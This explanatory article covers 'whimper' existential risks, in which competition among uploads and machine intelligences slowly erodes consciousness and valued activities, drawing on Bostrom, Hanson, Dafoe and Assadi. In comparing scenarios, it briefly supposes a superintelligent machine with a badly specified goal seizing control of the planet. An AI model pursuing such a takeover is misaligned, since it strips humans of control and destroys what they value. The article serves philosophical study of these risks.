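# Whimper scenarios: how a posthuman future could gradually lose what people value

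## What is a whimper, and how does it differ from other existential risks?

A whimper is a future in which a technologically advanced civilisation gradually and permanently loses what people value, without a single catastrophe such as a war or plague. Such a civilisation may look successful, since its computers design better computers, its output grows every year and its spacecraft settle new star systems. But it contains nobody whose life matters or who enjoys the wealth, and perhaps nobody who experiences anything at all. The loss results from a very long series of small changes, most of which made some enterprise a little more efficient.

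The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea under this name in 2002, and he and later writers mostly explain it as a result of competition. If whatever spreads or produces fastest wins, then consciousness, leisure, love and art last only as long as they help their bearers compete.

### Existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classified the whimper as one of several types of existential risk. He called a risk existential if its bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He reached that definition by grading risks by how many people they affect and how badly. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal.

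A "terminal" outcome can leave its victims alive but with little prospect of the life they hoped for. Bostrom's examples include severe, permanent brain damage or a lifetime in prison for one person, and permanent enslavement for a whole people. Whimpers fall under this half of the definition, because humanity could have trillions of living descendants and still have suffered an existential disaster. By the same standard, a horror such as a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not be an existential disaster. It would be endurable in Bostrom's sense, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

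A whimper also presupposes a posthuman civilisation, meaning a society whose members have physical or mental capacities far beyond those of present humans. Posthumans may be people now alive, or their children, after a great deal of enhancement, so the word does not imply that humans have died out. Some posthumans may be uploads. An upload is a mind copied from a brain into a computer, which does the processing that the neurons used to do. If the copy is good, it keeps the original's memories, skills, values and consciousness. As software, the mind can run faster, on more hardware and in many copies.

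### The four classes of 2002

Bostrom took his labels partly from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper". In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, for instance when a terrorist releases an engineered virus that kills everyone. In a crunch, people live on but never become posthuman. For example, civilisation might collapse, and the survivors might be unable to rebuild it because their ancestors used up the easily reached coal, oil and ores. In a shriek, a posthuman world arrives but realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. One of Bostrom's examples is an upload that uses each gain in intelligence to make itself smarter still, then remakes the world to suit its own tastes while everybody else stays at a roughly human level.

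Bostrom defines a whimper as a scenario in which a posthuman civilisation comes into being but then changes, slowly and with no way back, until "the things we value" have either vanished altogether or survive only as a tiny fraction of what was possible.

Under that definition, the loss is gradual, which distinguishes a whimper from a bang, though Bostrom gives no minimum duration. The loss is also irreversible, so ten thousand years of drudgery followed by a recovery would not count. The point of no return may come well before the loss itself. Bostrom thinks an evolutionary process of this kind could be difficult or impossible to stop once it has begun, and at that stage there may be no loss yet for anyone to notice.

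Finally, the loss is total or nearly so, measured against what the civilisation could have achieved rather than what exists today. A galaxy with a thousand planets of contented people, among billions of star systems used for mindless industry, would hold more happiness than Earth ever has and could still be a whimper. Bostrom is unsure whether to count worlds of roughly this sort, in which those who care about such things keep what they own but hold an ever smaller share of the whole. He writes that the answer depends on the size of the lost potential.

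### Tyranny, machine takeover and whimper compared

Suppose that in the year 4000 nobody makes or hears music, and let music stand for everything people value. This could come about in at least three ways.

In one scenario, a world government with severe religious convictions and perfect surveillance permanently bans music. In another, a superintelligent machine with a badly specified goal takes control of the planet and turns everything on it, including the concert halls, into hardware for its calculations. In the last, music disappears without anyone banning it. Uploads who spend their evenings playing the cello sell fewer hours of work than uploads who don't, so they can afford fewer copies of themselves, and their share of the population falls a little every year. Eventually the last of them either give up the cello or can no longer pay for the computers they run on.

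Only the last history is a whimper. The tyranny and the takeover each happen at an identifiable time, and each results from the aims of an agent, a government or a machine, that could have acted otherwise. The cellists have nobody to petition or overthrow. Their competitors may even like music and regret its loss, but any one of them who went back to it would be outcompeted too.

Bostrom classifies existential risks by their outcome and how it comes about, so the same cause can appear in several classes. A tyranny that permanently holds back technology is a crunch, while one that rules a posthuman world and realises only a small part of its potential is a shriek. A badly programmed superintelligence causes a bang if it annihilates humankind, or a shriek if a posthuman world continues under its faulty goals.

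### The two whimpers that Bostrom named

Apart from unforeseen ones, Bostrom thought two whimpers had a significant probability. One is that evolution could erode human potential, or even core values, because the activities people value may not be the ones that help them compete. He included a related scenario from the economist Robin Hanson, a race to colonise space in which selection favours whoever spends every resource on launching more probes.

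Bostrom's other whimper scenario is conquest by extraterrestrials. Humanity might one day spread across galaxies and meet a hostile civilisation with much better technology. Or the extraterrestrials' high-energy physics might trigger a change in the vacuum of space that spreads outward and destroys everything it reaches. Bostrom classes this as a whimper because such a widespread civilisation would take a long time to conquer or destroy. But the case fits his own definition poorly. A civilisation that loses a war does not evolve towards its end. The conquest would be a bang for each planet in turn, and slow overall only because the civilisation is so large.

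He gives the evolutionary whimper much higher priority than a meeting with extraterrestrials. He thinks such a meeting is very improbable any time soon, and nobody can do anything about it now, so later generations can safely deal with it. The evolutionary whimper might also take very long to play out, but near-term choices could put civilisation on a track that inevitably leads there. The only feasible way to avoid it may be never to start down that track.

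Bostrom does not count running out of resources in the distant future as a whimper or any other kind of existential risk. The part of the universe that humanity could ever colonise is finite, as far as anyone knows, so even a civilisation that does well will eventually use up its resources or watch them decay. But this would happen on an astronomical time-scale. By then humanity could have realised a good part of its potential, and such an ending may be the best one available.

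### The classification of 2013

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, replaced all four classes with new ones based on whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest level feasible. Humanity may die out before it reaches maturity (human extinction), or survive but never reach it (permanent stagnation). It may reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" (flawed realisation), or reach it successfully but have its prospects ruined afterwards (subsequent ruination). "Humanity" here means intelligent life that originated on Earth rather than the biological species, so a transformation of human beings into something else is not in itself a catastrophe.

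Bostrom's classification has no separate class for whimpers. It divides them among three headings, two of which are subdivisions of flawed realisation. In an unconsummated realisation, humanity has mature technology but never puts it to good use. Bostrom's example is a world in which machines without consciousness have replaced biological minds. It is very wealthy and capable, but "in a relevant sense uninhabited". In an ephemeral realisation, the technology serves good ends for a while, but the arrangement is unsustainable from the start. Bostrom includes harmful competition in a large population of machine intelligences and the wasteful colonisation race under this heading. He moves hostile extraterrestrials to the third heading, subsequent ruination.

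| Scenario | Class in 2002 | Class in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war kills everyone | Bang | Human extinction |
| Civilisation collapses and never recovers | Crunch | Permanent stagnation |
| A tyranny rules an advanced world for good and wastes its promise | Shriek | Flawed realisation |
| Unconscious machines replace conscious minds | Whimper, if it happens by degrees | Flawed realisation (unconsummated) |
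| Competition or a colonisation race wears away what people value | Whimper | Flawed realisation (ephemeral) |
| Extraterrestrials slowly conquer a spacefaring humanity | Whimper | Subsequent ruination |
| The universe runs out of usable resources after a long and good history | No existential risk | No existential risk |

The change is more than a relabelling, because the category now depends on whether the fault was already present when humanity reached maturity, however quickly the loss follows. Wars between great powers therefore now stand beside evolutionary competition as causes of an ephemeral realisation. The fault Bostrom most suspects is a permanent split into rival factions. The approach to maturity might be the last and best chance to form what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, able to solve its internal coordination problems.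 On this view, the evolutionary whimper results from a mistake in the initial set-up, which people can still influence. He argues that subsequent ruination needs no attention in practice, since the present generation can influence it only by reaching maturity in good condition.

Bostrom is also more open in 2013 about a difficulty with the old definition's phrase "the things we value". An observer can recognise extinction or stagnation by descriptive criteria alone, but has to make a value judgement to call a realisation flawed or a prospect ruined, and people may disagree about that judgement.

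### "Value erosion" and "evolutionary future"

Two later terms keep the competitive explanation but drop much of the rest. The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined one of them, "value erosion". The *Value erosion* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists a July 2019 item of that name that he wrote for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The definition that others cite came a year later.

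Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, generalised the familiar worry that developers racing to build advanced AI will cut corners on safety. He argued that wherever a human value trades off against competitive performance, intense competition gives decision makers a reason to sacrifice the value. His present-day examples are privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. In the long run, he wrote, the same pressure could spread "forms of life", including countries, companies and autonomous AI systems, that lock in bad values.

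Dafoe (2022) repeated the definition with small changes ("undesirable" values in place of "bad" ones) and added a case. Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for a hearing in Congress included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Whatever its merits, this is an example of resisting a good thing, here a more competitive market, on the grounds that a rival abroad would gain from it.

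In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The comparison is with the world that would have resulted if the dominant actors had been able to choose deliberately before the competition ran its course. The definition excludes compromises that leave every party half satisfied, because the parties chose them, and competition set up for a purpose, such as an election. Assadi wanted a term that left open whether the result is bad.

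His historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, and over thousands of years they displaced or absorbed nearly everyone else. Nobody chose this, and most people at the time would probably have refused it. Yet the resulting world contains many good things, and Assadi grants the same about the products of evolutionary processes in general.

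The three terms therefore cover different sets of futures. The slow conquest by extraterrestrials is a whimper in the 2002 sense, but it involves no value erosion in Dafoe's sense, because nobody on the losing side gave up a value for an advantage. The loss of privacy to commercial pressure is a present-day case of the mechanism behind value erosion, but it is not a whimper, because there is no posthuman civilisation yet and most of what people value is still there. A future that nobody chose, but that people today would admire if they could see it, is an evolutionary future but involves neither a whimper nor value erosion.

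Humanity could also choose a bad future. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it likes, and points out that humanity could still pick one that looks the most desirable but is dismally flawed. Assadi uses "value erosion" only for cases where an evolutionary future falls drastically short of what was possible. He considers such a shortfall plausible, but most of his paper is about how an evolutionary future might come about or be avoided, and he leaves how good or bad it would be to later work.

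## How could competition remove what people value without a disaster?

Bostrom set out the mechanism in eleven short steps in an appendix to his 2002 paper. He presented them as something like "a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments" rather than as a proof. The last step is that an evolutionary whimper may result if nobody coordinates to prevent it and future conditions do not happen to reward the activities people value.

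Links 1 to 8 describe the danger, and they make up four steps. Selection still acts on humans, though slowly. Digital minds could copy themselves almost at once, and would therefore evolve much faster. The activities people value may cost more than they return. Agents who keep them up would then lose ground to agents who don't. (Links 9 to 11 concern a remedy, such as taxing the more ruthless competitors, which Bostrom thought only a singleton could carry out.)

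The steps in this argument are not equally well supported. Continued selection is an observation, but the speed of digital evolution is deduced from technology that does not exist yet. The claim that valued activities won't help in competition is a conjecture, and even if it is true, the conclusion that those activities will decline requires further assumptions.

### The Panglossian view

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, builds on the warning that evolution does not always lead from simple life to more complex life. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. People who hold this view note that single-celled life gave rise to animals with minds, and later to language and reason. They add that in the last few centuries people have come to live longer, produce more and know more. They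 conclude that evolution, whether of genes, ideas or technology, will probably go on producing good things.

Bostrom objects that the past progress may have been luck, and that even a reliable trend can come to an end.

Bostrom's case for luck depends on an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can see only some of the possible evidence. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life appears, it dies out before anyone evolves who can wonder about its origin. Out of a million such planets, a thousand would produce observers, all of whom would look back on an unbroken record of success. Observers would see the same kind of record if life had produced them on all million planets. People on Earth therefore can't tell from their own record whether progress was likely or lucky. Bostrom says that getting around this problem would take a much closer study of evolutionary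 history.

The selection effect weakens only the Panglossian's evidence from developments that had to happen before anyone could ask whether evolution tends toward good outcomes. People could already ask that in 1700, so the effect gives no reason to discount the growth in wealth and life expectancy since then. For these recent gains, Bostrom needs his other objection, that the conditions behind a good trend may not last. He argues that we should be agnostic about how evolution will turn out, and does not predict that it will turn out badly.

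### Selection still acts on humans, but slowly

In links 2 and 3, Bostrom explains why people notice so little evolution in their own species. Biological evolution takes many generations, and a human generation takes at least about fifteen years. He cites a 2001 twin study of Western women by Kirk. University-educated women had 35% lower fitness, meaning a smaller contribution to the next generation, than women with less than seven years of education. Roman Catholic women had about 20% higher fitness than women of other religions. Differences like these change a population only if the traits behind them pass from parents to children, through genes or upbringing.

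Bostrom also argues that human nature is in an evolutionary disequilibrium, because people's inherited dispositions don't fit the modern world. People who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs as often as they could, but hardly anyone does. Couples in rich countries use birth control and have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programmes would keep alive any they couldn't support. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and a love of children, which were enough to produce descendants before contraception.

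Bostrom expects that if technology and social organisation stayed as they are, people would eventually evolve a direct desire for many children or an instinctive aversion to birth control. A culture that encourages large families might spread sooner. His example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and sees many children as a blessing. He writes that the average Hutterite woman has nine children.

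That figure comes from research published in 1953 and is out of date. According to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*, Hutterite women averaged more than ten live births until the middle of the twentieth century. The rate began to fall in the 1960s and was down to 4.8 by 1990, because Hutterites married later, had fewer children and left the colonies more often. Their population is still growing, and a 2024 directory lists 58,392 of them in 544 North American colonies, up from 483 colonies in 2009. But because their birth rate halved in about thirty years, they are weak evidence for a trait that will one day take over the species.

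Other groups fit the prediction better. People in the United States who speak Yiddish at home, nearly all of them Ultra-Orthodox Jews, averaged about 6.6 children per woman between 2000 and 2021. N-IUSSP's *Fertility and nuptiality of Ultra-Orthodox Jews in the United States* reports a slightly higher rate in the second decade than in the first. Stone notes in *Ultra-Orthodox fertility and marriage in the United States* that high-fertility groups have persisted in many societies where most families are small. In principle, one such group is enough for the prediction to hold, if its birth rate stays high and most of its children remain in the group.

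The prediction assumes that traits are inherited and that the environment stays the same. But the environment does change, and the Hutterites show how quickly a culture can change before selection has had much effect on it. If humans were the only agents to consider, the argument might well end here.

### Digital minds copy themselves almost at once

Link 4 removes the delay. It assumes that uploads, or machine intelligences of similar ability, will exist and can get the hardware they need. This is a conjecture about technology, since nobody has yet uploaded a human mind, but most of what Bostrom says next follows from it. A copy of an upload starts as an adult and needs no schooling. Bostrom suggests in his 2004 paper that such a population could double within days. Even if it doubled only once a week, one upload would become more than eight billion after 33 weeks, as long as somebody supplied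 the computers.

Copying also transmits values far more reliably than parents do, because a copy begins with exactly the values of the original. A child raised in a Hutterite colony, for example, can leave it. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) concluded that selection on values, which has trouble keeping up with the modern world, would again become a powerful force in history.

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether she has copies, so she asks only whether the copy's life would be worth living on the wages it could earn. When wages are high enough, she may agree even if the copy starts life in debt for its own brain and body. The next copy faces the same question, and copying goes on until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest income she will accept. Many of the earlier lawyers lose their jobs, although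 there are now more lawyers than ever, and a large share of them are copies of one person.

Most uploads might refuse these terms, but Hanson's argument requires only that a few accept, provided there are enough of them that they can't collude to keep wages up. As wages drop, the population comes to consist of copies of capable people who will work for very little and who value life even when it is hard.

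Foresight could speed up this loss. Hanson expects investors to look for the most capable and adaptable candidates from the beginning, because those are the most likely to repay their loans. Bostrom adds that minds able to predict what competition will reward can change themselves in advance. A society that saw competition coming might cut back on leisure before any rival had overtaken it. Foreseeing the outcome would help these agents avoid it only if they could also agree to act together.

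### Why incomes could fall to subsistence

Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), put economic growth over the previous three decades at about 3% a year and population growth at just over 1%. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that such a gap could not last, because when workers became better off, more of their children would survive and the larger population would bring wages back down. Incomes have nevertheless risen for two centuries, which Bostrom explains by the economy growing faster than Malthus expected and people having fewer children. Humans reproduce slowly and do not want as many children as they could have, but neither limit would necessarily apply to uploads.

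Expansion into space would not solve the problem for long. After *t* years, a civilisation spreading in every direction at the speed of light would occupy a sphere with a radius of *t* light years. The sphere's volume is proportional to *t*³, so its yearly growth rate is 3/*t*, or 3% in year 100, 1% in year 300 and 0.1% in year 3,000.

An unchecked population grows exponentially. Between the years 1,000 and 2,000, the sphere of reachable space becomes eight times as large, while a population growing at 1% a year becomes about 21,000 times as large. Uploads that doubled every week would outgrow the new territory almost immediately. This part of the argument is a strong deduction because it assumes only that nothing travels faster than light and that nobody limits the copying.

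Uploads' wages would settle near the cost of keeping them running. Hanson, quoted in Gizmodo, says that cost for an em, his word for an upload, includes the hardware that runs the mind, a share of the job training split among all the trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. If a million copies share the training, each copy's share is small. The resulting wage could be far less than a biological human needs to survive. Bostrom points out that a welfare programme guaranteeing every upload an income would very quickly go bankrupt if copying were unlimited.

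Hanson expects selection among uploads to favour whatever brings a lineage the highest return in the long run. Uploads who spent everything on copies would multiply fastest at first, then fall behind lineages that also invested in skills. He therefore does not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, but selection would remove spending on "frills" that do not add enough to productivity.

### The "dream time"

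Hanson's blog essay *This is the Dream Time* (2009) describes present abundance as a brief exception. Growth in income per head has to end. If income only doubled every century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, but our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Even if one person owned the whole galaxy, technology would have to get about 10^2930 times that person's present income out of every atom.

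Groups with many children already exist, and Hanson thinks they will eventually grow faster than the economy unless strong central controls stop them. Most of our distant descendants would then live close to subsistence, as most of our ancestors did.

Hanson took the name "dreamtime" from Aboriginal Australian belief, in which it is the period that established society's values and laws. He thinks people in our own era can act on wildly false beliefs, and on values that don't help them survive or reproduce, because wealth protects them from the consequences and the world changes faster than behaviour can adapt. He expects our descendants to be basically happy, but puzzled that people who could have afforded so many children had so few.

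Assadi gives a related reason why uncompetitive practices that survive today may not last. Technology now changes so quickly that a practice that is competitive under one set of conditions has no time to spread before those conditions change. This helps explain why many practices survive that seem to put a country at a disadvantage, such as limiting nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels, which are generally more dangerous. If technological progress eventually slows or stops, the most competitive practices will have enough time to spread.

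Growth per head is close to certain to end on Hanson's time-scale, but the fall to subsistence depends on the political assumption that reproduction stays unrestricted. A reader commented under the essay that whoever is in charge will tend to restrict reproduction where it causes trouble, so poverty might prevail in some parts of the universe and not in others. Looking back fifteen years later in *Dreamtime Drift* (2024), Hanson wrote that he had not thought much about how hard and painful a return to stronger selection might be.

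Poverty alone would not produce a whimper. Most people in farming societies lived close to subsistence, and they still sang, fell in love and held festivals. Low incomes remove the surplus that people spend on things that bring no return, so music and love would disappear only if they were among those things.

### Valued activities may cost more than they return

Bostrom makes this claim in link 5. He called those who keep up such activities "hobbyists" in 2002 and "eudaemonic agents" in 2004. A eudaemonic agent is conscious and spends part of its resources on activities worthwhile in themselves.

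Bostrom agrees that play and friendship evolved because they were useful, but they may not stay useful. Play presumably helped young primates survive and reproduce, and humans inherited both the habit and the pleasure. That pleasure was adapted to an old environment. If a new environment rewards something else, the agents that do well in it need not share our tastes. They might hand over one mental function after another to specialised software until no conscious mind was left, or they might stay conscious and do nothing but work.

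This shows only that valued activities could stop giving a competitive advantage, not that they will. The claim that they will is the most important step in the argument and has the least evidence behind it. Bostrom says that we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve it.

Some of what people value would probably survive competition because it also makes workers more productive. If an upload played the cello for an hour and then worked enough better to make up for the time, she would lose nothing to her rivals, and Hanson lists leisure among the investments that a successful lineage might make. But competition would put pressure on her to give up a second hour if it did nothing for her work. How much would disappear therefore depends on how much of what people enjoy also makes digital workers productive, which nobody knows.

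### Relative and absolute loss

Suppose there is a gap, and living well uses up resources. In link 6, Bostrom distinguishes relative loss, in which a type of agent's share of all resources shrinks, from absolute loss, in which its own holdings shrink, eventually to nothing.

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 5% a year. The other spends about 1% of its wealth each year on living well and grows by 4%. After *t* years, the second group's share of the total is 1 / (1 + (1.05/1.04)^*t*).

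| Years | Wealth of the group that reinvests everything (start = 1) | Wealth of the group that spends on living well (start = 1) | Second group's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 132 | 51 | 28% |
| 500 | 39 billion | 330 million | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 0.007% |

In the first year the second group's share falls by about a quarter of a percentage point, which hardly anyone would notice. Nobody takes the group's wealth, and it is richer every year than it was the year before. The shares depend almost entirely on the gap between the two growth rates, so growth of 2% against 1% would give almost the same result.

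The example assumes that the gap lasts for centuries and that neither group changes its habits. The second group could stop its decline at any time by saving more, but it would then give up what distinguished it.

It also assumes growth that could not continue indefinitely. The argument from the expanding sphere implies that the return on wealth must eventually fall, and relative loss can then turn into absolute loss. If the return drops to 0.5% a year and the second group keeps spending 1% of its wealth a year, its capital will shrink. To keep what it has, the group would have to spend less.

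Bostrom's 2002 paper left open whether relative loss amounts to a whimper. In his 2004 paper he called it a disaster even if the number of eudaemonic agents doesn't fall, because their rivals would consume space, sunlight and matter that the eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. But he also says that agents who care about nothing worthwhile could be beneficial on balance, if they increased total resources so much that the eudaemonic agents ended up with more. Property-owning robots without feelings could in theory have this effect.

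These remarks are compatible. If the fast-growing group creates wealth that would not otherwise exist, the slower group is no worse off for having a small share. But if the fast-growing group gets its wealth by occupying star systems that the slower group would have reached later, everything the slower group would have done there is lost. The shares in the table are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether anything of value has been lost.

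### What secure property rights change

According to link 7, if property rights were enforced almost perfectly, hobbyists would lose only relative to others. Nobody could take what they own, and they could keep it indefinitely if they lived within their income. Hanson described much the same position for people who own shares and land when uploads arrive. They could stop working and still get richer, though their descendants would make up a declining fraction of the population and hold a declining fraction of its wealth. He advised readers to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

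This protection covers only owners. Someone whose wealth is mostly their ability to work has little left when wages collapse, however well the courts function. Hanson advised buying other assets beforehand, and he thought it better to tax uploads and compensate the losers than to ban uploading.

Property rights protect only what somebody already owns. Almost everything beyond Earth is unclaimed, and the scenario assumes that agents who spend nothing on enjoyment will usually reach it first. Bostrom describes this as a vast opportunity cost that remains even if all existing property is secure.

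Property rights also don't protect the values of the people who hold them. An owner can lose interest in music over the centuries, or leave everything to heirs who care only about growth. Unless as many agents change in the other direction, eudaemonic agents decline even if no one violates their property rights. Free-riding is another problem. A million people may all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the far future, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference, so they spend their money on something else.

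Finally, enforcement might fail, since Bostrom doubts that anyone could protect property almost perfectly over cosmic distances. The richer side might seize power in a coup or influence governments to pass laws in its favour. Each side could steal from the other, but he expects the more productive side to gain overall. In link 8 he concludes that without near-perfect enforcement we would have to fear the hobbyists' extinction, because they would compete less efficiently for the same niche.

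Bostrom weakened that conclusion two years later because intelligent agents, unlike plants and animals, can form alliances. He sees no reason why a war over resources should put all the eudaemonic agents on one side and all their rivals on the other. Some eudaemonic agents might join the winning coalition. They might then be safe permanently after the victory if advanced minds could bind themselves to an alliance forever and let others verify this by scanning them.

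## What would be left in a world shaped by competition?

Even if agents who spend nothing on living well do win, we still don't know what they would be like, or whether any would have a life worth living. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom described two such populations, one in which nobody is conscious any more and another in which minds are still conscious but do nothing except work.

### The Mindless Outsourcers

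This scenario starts with uploads who have made many copies of themselves. Neuroscience and artificial intelligence advance until engineers can isolate a single mental function, such as arithmetic or language, and connect it to functions taken from other uploads. Bostrom calls these functions modules. They may need some training before they can communicate with each other. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and therefore earn more. Competition thus favours standardisation, though several standards might survive with translators between them.

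Uploads then begin to pay for mental work they used to do themselves. An upload who does her accounts once a month can rent an arithmetic module for a few seconds instead of maintaining her own all year. She can hire a language module to put her thoughts into words, and eventually an "executive-module" that scans her goals and manages her affairs accordingly. Other uploads keep these abilities because they enjoy using them, as some people grow their own vegetables even though the shop sells them for less. These uploads are less efficient and are outcompeted over time.

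Each purchase gives an upload better service for less money, and no single purchase kills her. But an upload who buys her arithmetic, speech and decisions from outside suppliers is hardly a person any longer. If enough uploads do this, only a network of specialised services that trade with one another will remain.

For this to happen, mental functions must be cleanly separable from the rest of a mind. A rented language module must express its client's thoughts about as well as her own did, although it did not develop together with the rest of her mind. Renting the module, including finding a supplier, checking its work and exchanging information, must also cost less than keeping her own. Companies face the same choice when they decide whether to employ an accountant or hire an outside firm. Bostrom refers to the large economic literature on that question, in which the classic work is a 1937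 paper by Ronald Coase.

Bostrom admits that outsourcing might be less efficient than keeping abilities together in one mind. The most efficient unit could be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind. Perhaps a mathematics module works well only if engineers tailor it to a particular language module, and both to a particular executive module, so that standard parts are almost useless. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this, and nobody has evidence either way. Human-type minds may be the best arrangement only under the limits of human neurology. Once engineers can copy modules at will and send large amounts of information between parts of different minds, the best arrangement may be much smaller, much larger or of a different kind.

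The scenario also assumes that the resulting network is not conscious. Bostrom supports this by comparing the network to things that people already treat as having no welfare of their own. Companies and states are complex, but we usually value them only for what they do for the people in them. We also don't think that erasing a piece of software wrongs it, or that a surgeon harms anyone by removing the part of a brain that causes epilepsy, if the patient is better off.

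These comparisons may not carry over. A company's departments exchange very little information compared with parts of a brain, and closely connected modules might resemble the brain more. If some of the larger networks were conscious, the world would be strange, but it would still contain experience. Bostrom's view allows for this possibility, because he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. He would consider it a catastrophe if machines replaced biological humans and none of the machines were conscious beings whose welfare matters.

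Ten years later, in his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described such a world as "a Disneyland with no children", full of economic and technical marvels that nobody is there to enjoy. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander quoted the passage in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex.

*Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2014), an excerpt from the same book, gives two routes to a workforce without consciousness besides a trade in modules. Engineers might build artificial intelligence from scratch on a plan quite unlike the brain's, or they might keep improving uploads until little of the human original was left. Either could happen even if minds are never split into standard pieces. But both routes depend on unconscious designs being at least as productive as conscious ones for nearly all work, and nobody knows whether they are.

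### All-Work-And-No-Fun

In Bostrom's other scenario, consciousness survives but the activities that make it worth having become rare or disappear. His examples include humour, love, games, art, sex, dancing, conversation, philosophy, food, friendship, parenting and sport. In future the fittest way to live might be non-stop drudgery, "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom says that world would be radically impoverished even if every worker in it were conscious.

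All-Work-And-No-Fun could happen without anyone taking minds apart, but only if dull work pays best, minds can do it indefinitely without play, company or rest that they enjoy, and conscious minds remain the cheapest way to get it done. The last condition is doubtful, because drab and repetitive tasks are usually the easiest to automate. If unconscious software took them over, the conscious workers would either move to more varied jobs or have none. All-Work-And-No-Fun might therefore be a stage on the way to a world without consciousness.

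While it lasted, the workers might be happy or miserable, and in 2014 Bostrom considered which was more likely. He warned readers against judging this by how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families again. He also didn't want to rely on surveys of present-day people. Most respondents around the world call themselves quite happy or very happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but uploads would live in different circumstances, and their moods would be easy to change with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. In an unregulated economy, the owners of capital would choose the mood that earned them most, so uploads' happiness would depend on which state of mind was most productive.

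A world shaped by competition might be pleasant. Most humans are at least moderately happy, which suggests that some happiness was useful to them. But it was useful to hunter-gatherers on the savannah, perhaps because cheerfulness showed others that a person was healthy and well connected. Joyful workers might waste energy or have flights of fancy that most employers don't want. Workers with a sullen or anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes might get more done.

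To show how bad this could be, Bostrom imagines someone running up a steep treadmill, gasping for breath, whose next break, in 49 years, will be her death. A world of such lives would be worse than an empty one, because suffering is bad in itself and not merely a lost opportunity. He also describes the opposite case, in which uploads are never ill and work in mountaintop palaces, since virtual surroundings are cheap. If joyful eagerness is the best state for most jobs, he writes, their world could be "quite paradisiacal". He doesn't claim that either case is more likely.

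### Hanson's *The Age of Em*

Hanson (2016) expects something closer to the pleasant version. *The Age of Em* applies standard economics and social science to a world of cheap uploads, competitive markets and light regulation. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of an upload's hardware and utilities. Scans of about a thousand people competing for jobs, and about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, would be enough to push wages that low. Uploads would work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience. Most wages would go to copies of the thousand most productive originals, who would be about as exceptional as heads of state or Olympic gold medallists are now.

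Hanson thinks that people this poor could still live well. They would spend their leisure in comfortable, beautiful virtual places, and they need not suffer hunger, sickness or grime. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, quotes two more reasons from the book in his review for Econlib (2016). Automation would leave uploads with jobs that are at least modestly challenging, and few would feel ashamed of their low status, since most others would be poor too. If Hanson is right about automation, competition would remove much of the drudgery in Bostrom's scenario, but the workers would still exist.

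Other features of this world are harder to judge. Most uploads would be temporary copies, made for a short task and then deleted. Hanson expects them to regard deletion as choosing not to remember part of their life, rather than as death. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Alexander gives the example of an upload who takes a holiday every day. Each morning her employer makes a thousand copies of her, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. If asked, the copies would sincerely report a good deal of leisure, because each remembers a life of constant holidays. But at any given moment 99.9% of the employer's uploads are at work, and these copies are deleted without ever having any leisure themselves.

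Hanson argues that the uploads would fare well because productive people tend to be happier. This is some evidence, since employers would copy people who already like to work. But productive people today also enjoy high pay and admiration, and a copy earning a subsistence wage would get much less of either.

He also argues that his world does well by the standards people usually apply to distant futures. In *Choices*, the chapter on whether this future would be good or bad, he cites a study in which people judged possible versions of 2050. The participants cared mainly about whether future people would be honest, warm and friendly, and little about pleasure, poverty or freedom. Hanson thinks this is because people think about the far future abstractly, and partly to make a good impression on others. If so, their answers are a poor guide to whether such a life is good for the person living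 it.

Even if Hanson is right about the quality of these lives, he describes only a short period. He expects it to last a year or two by human clocks, although fast uploads would experience it as thousands of years, and he says little about what would follow. A good age of uploads could therefore come before either of Bostrom's scenarios. Hanson expects his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and to at least 10% without assuming them.

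### How far employers could change a mind

Hanson's uploads stay recognisably human because he assumes nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them. Employers could make small adjustments but would be unlikely to remove a major human capacity. He still expects some inclinations to weaken, such as those toward art, sex or parenting.

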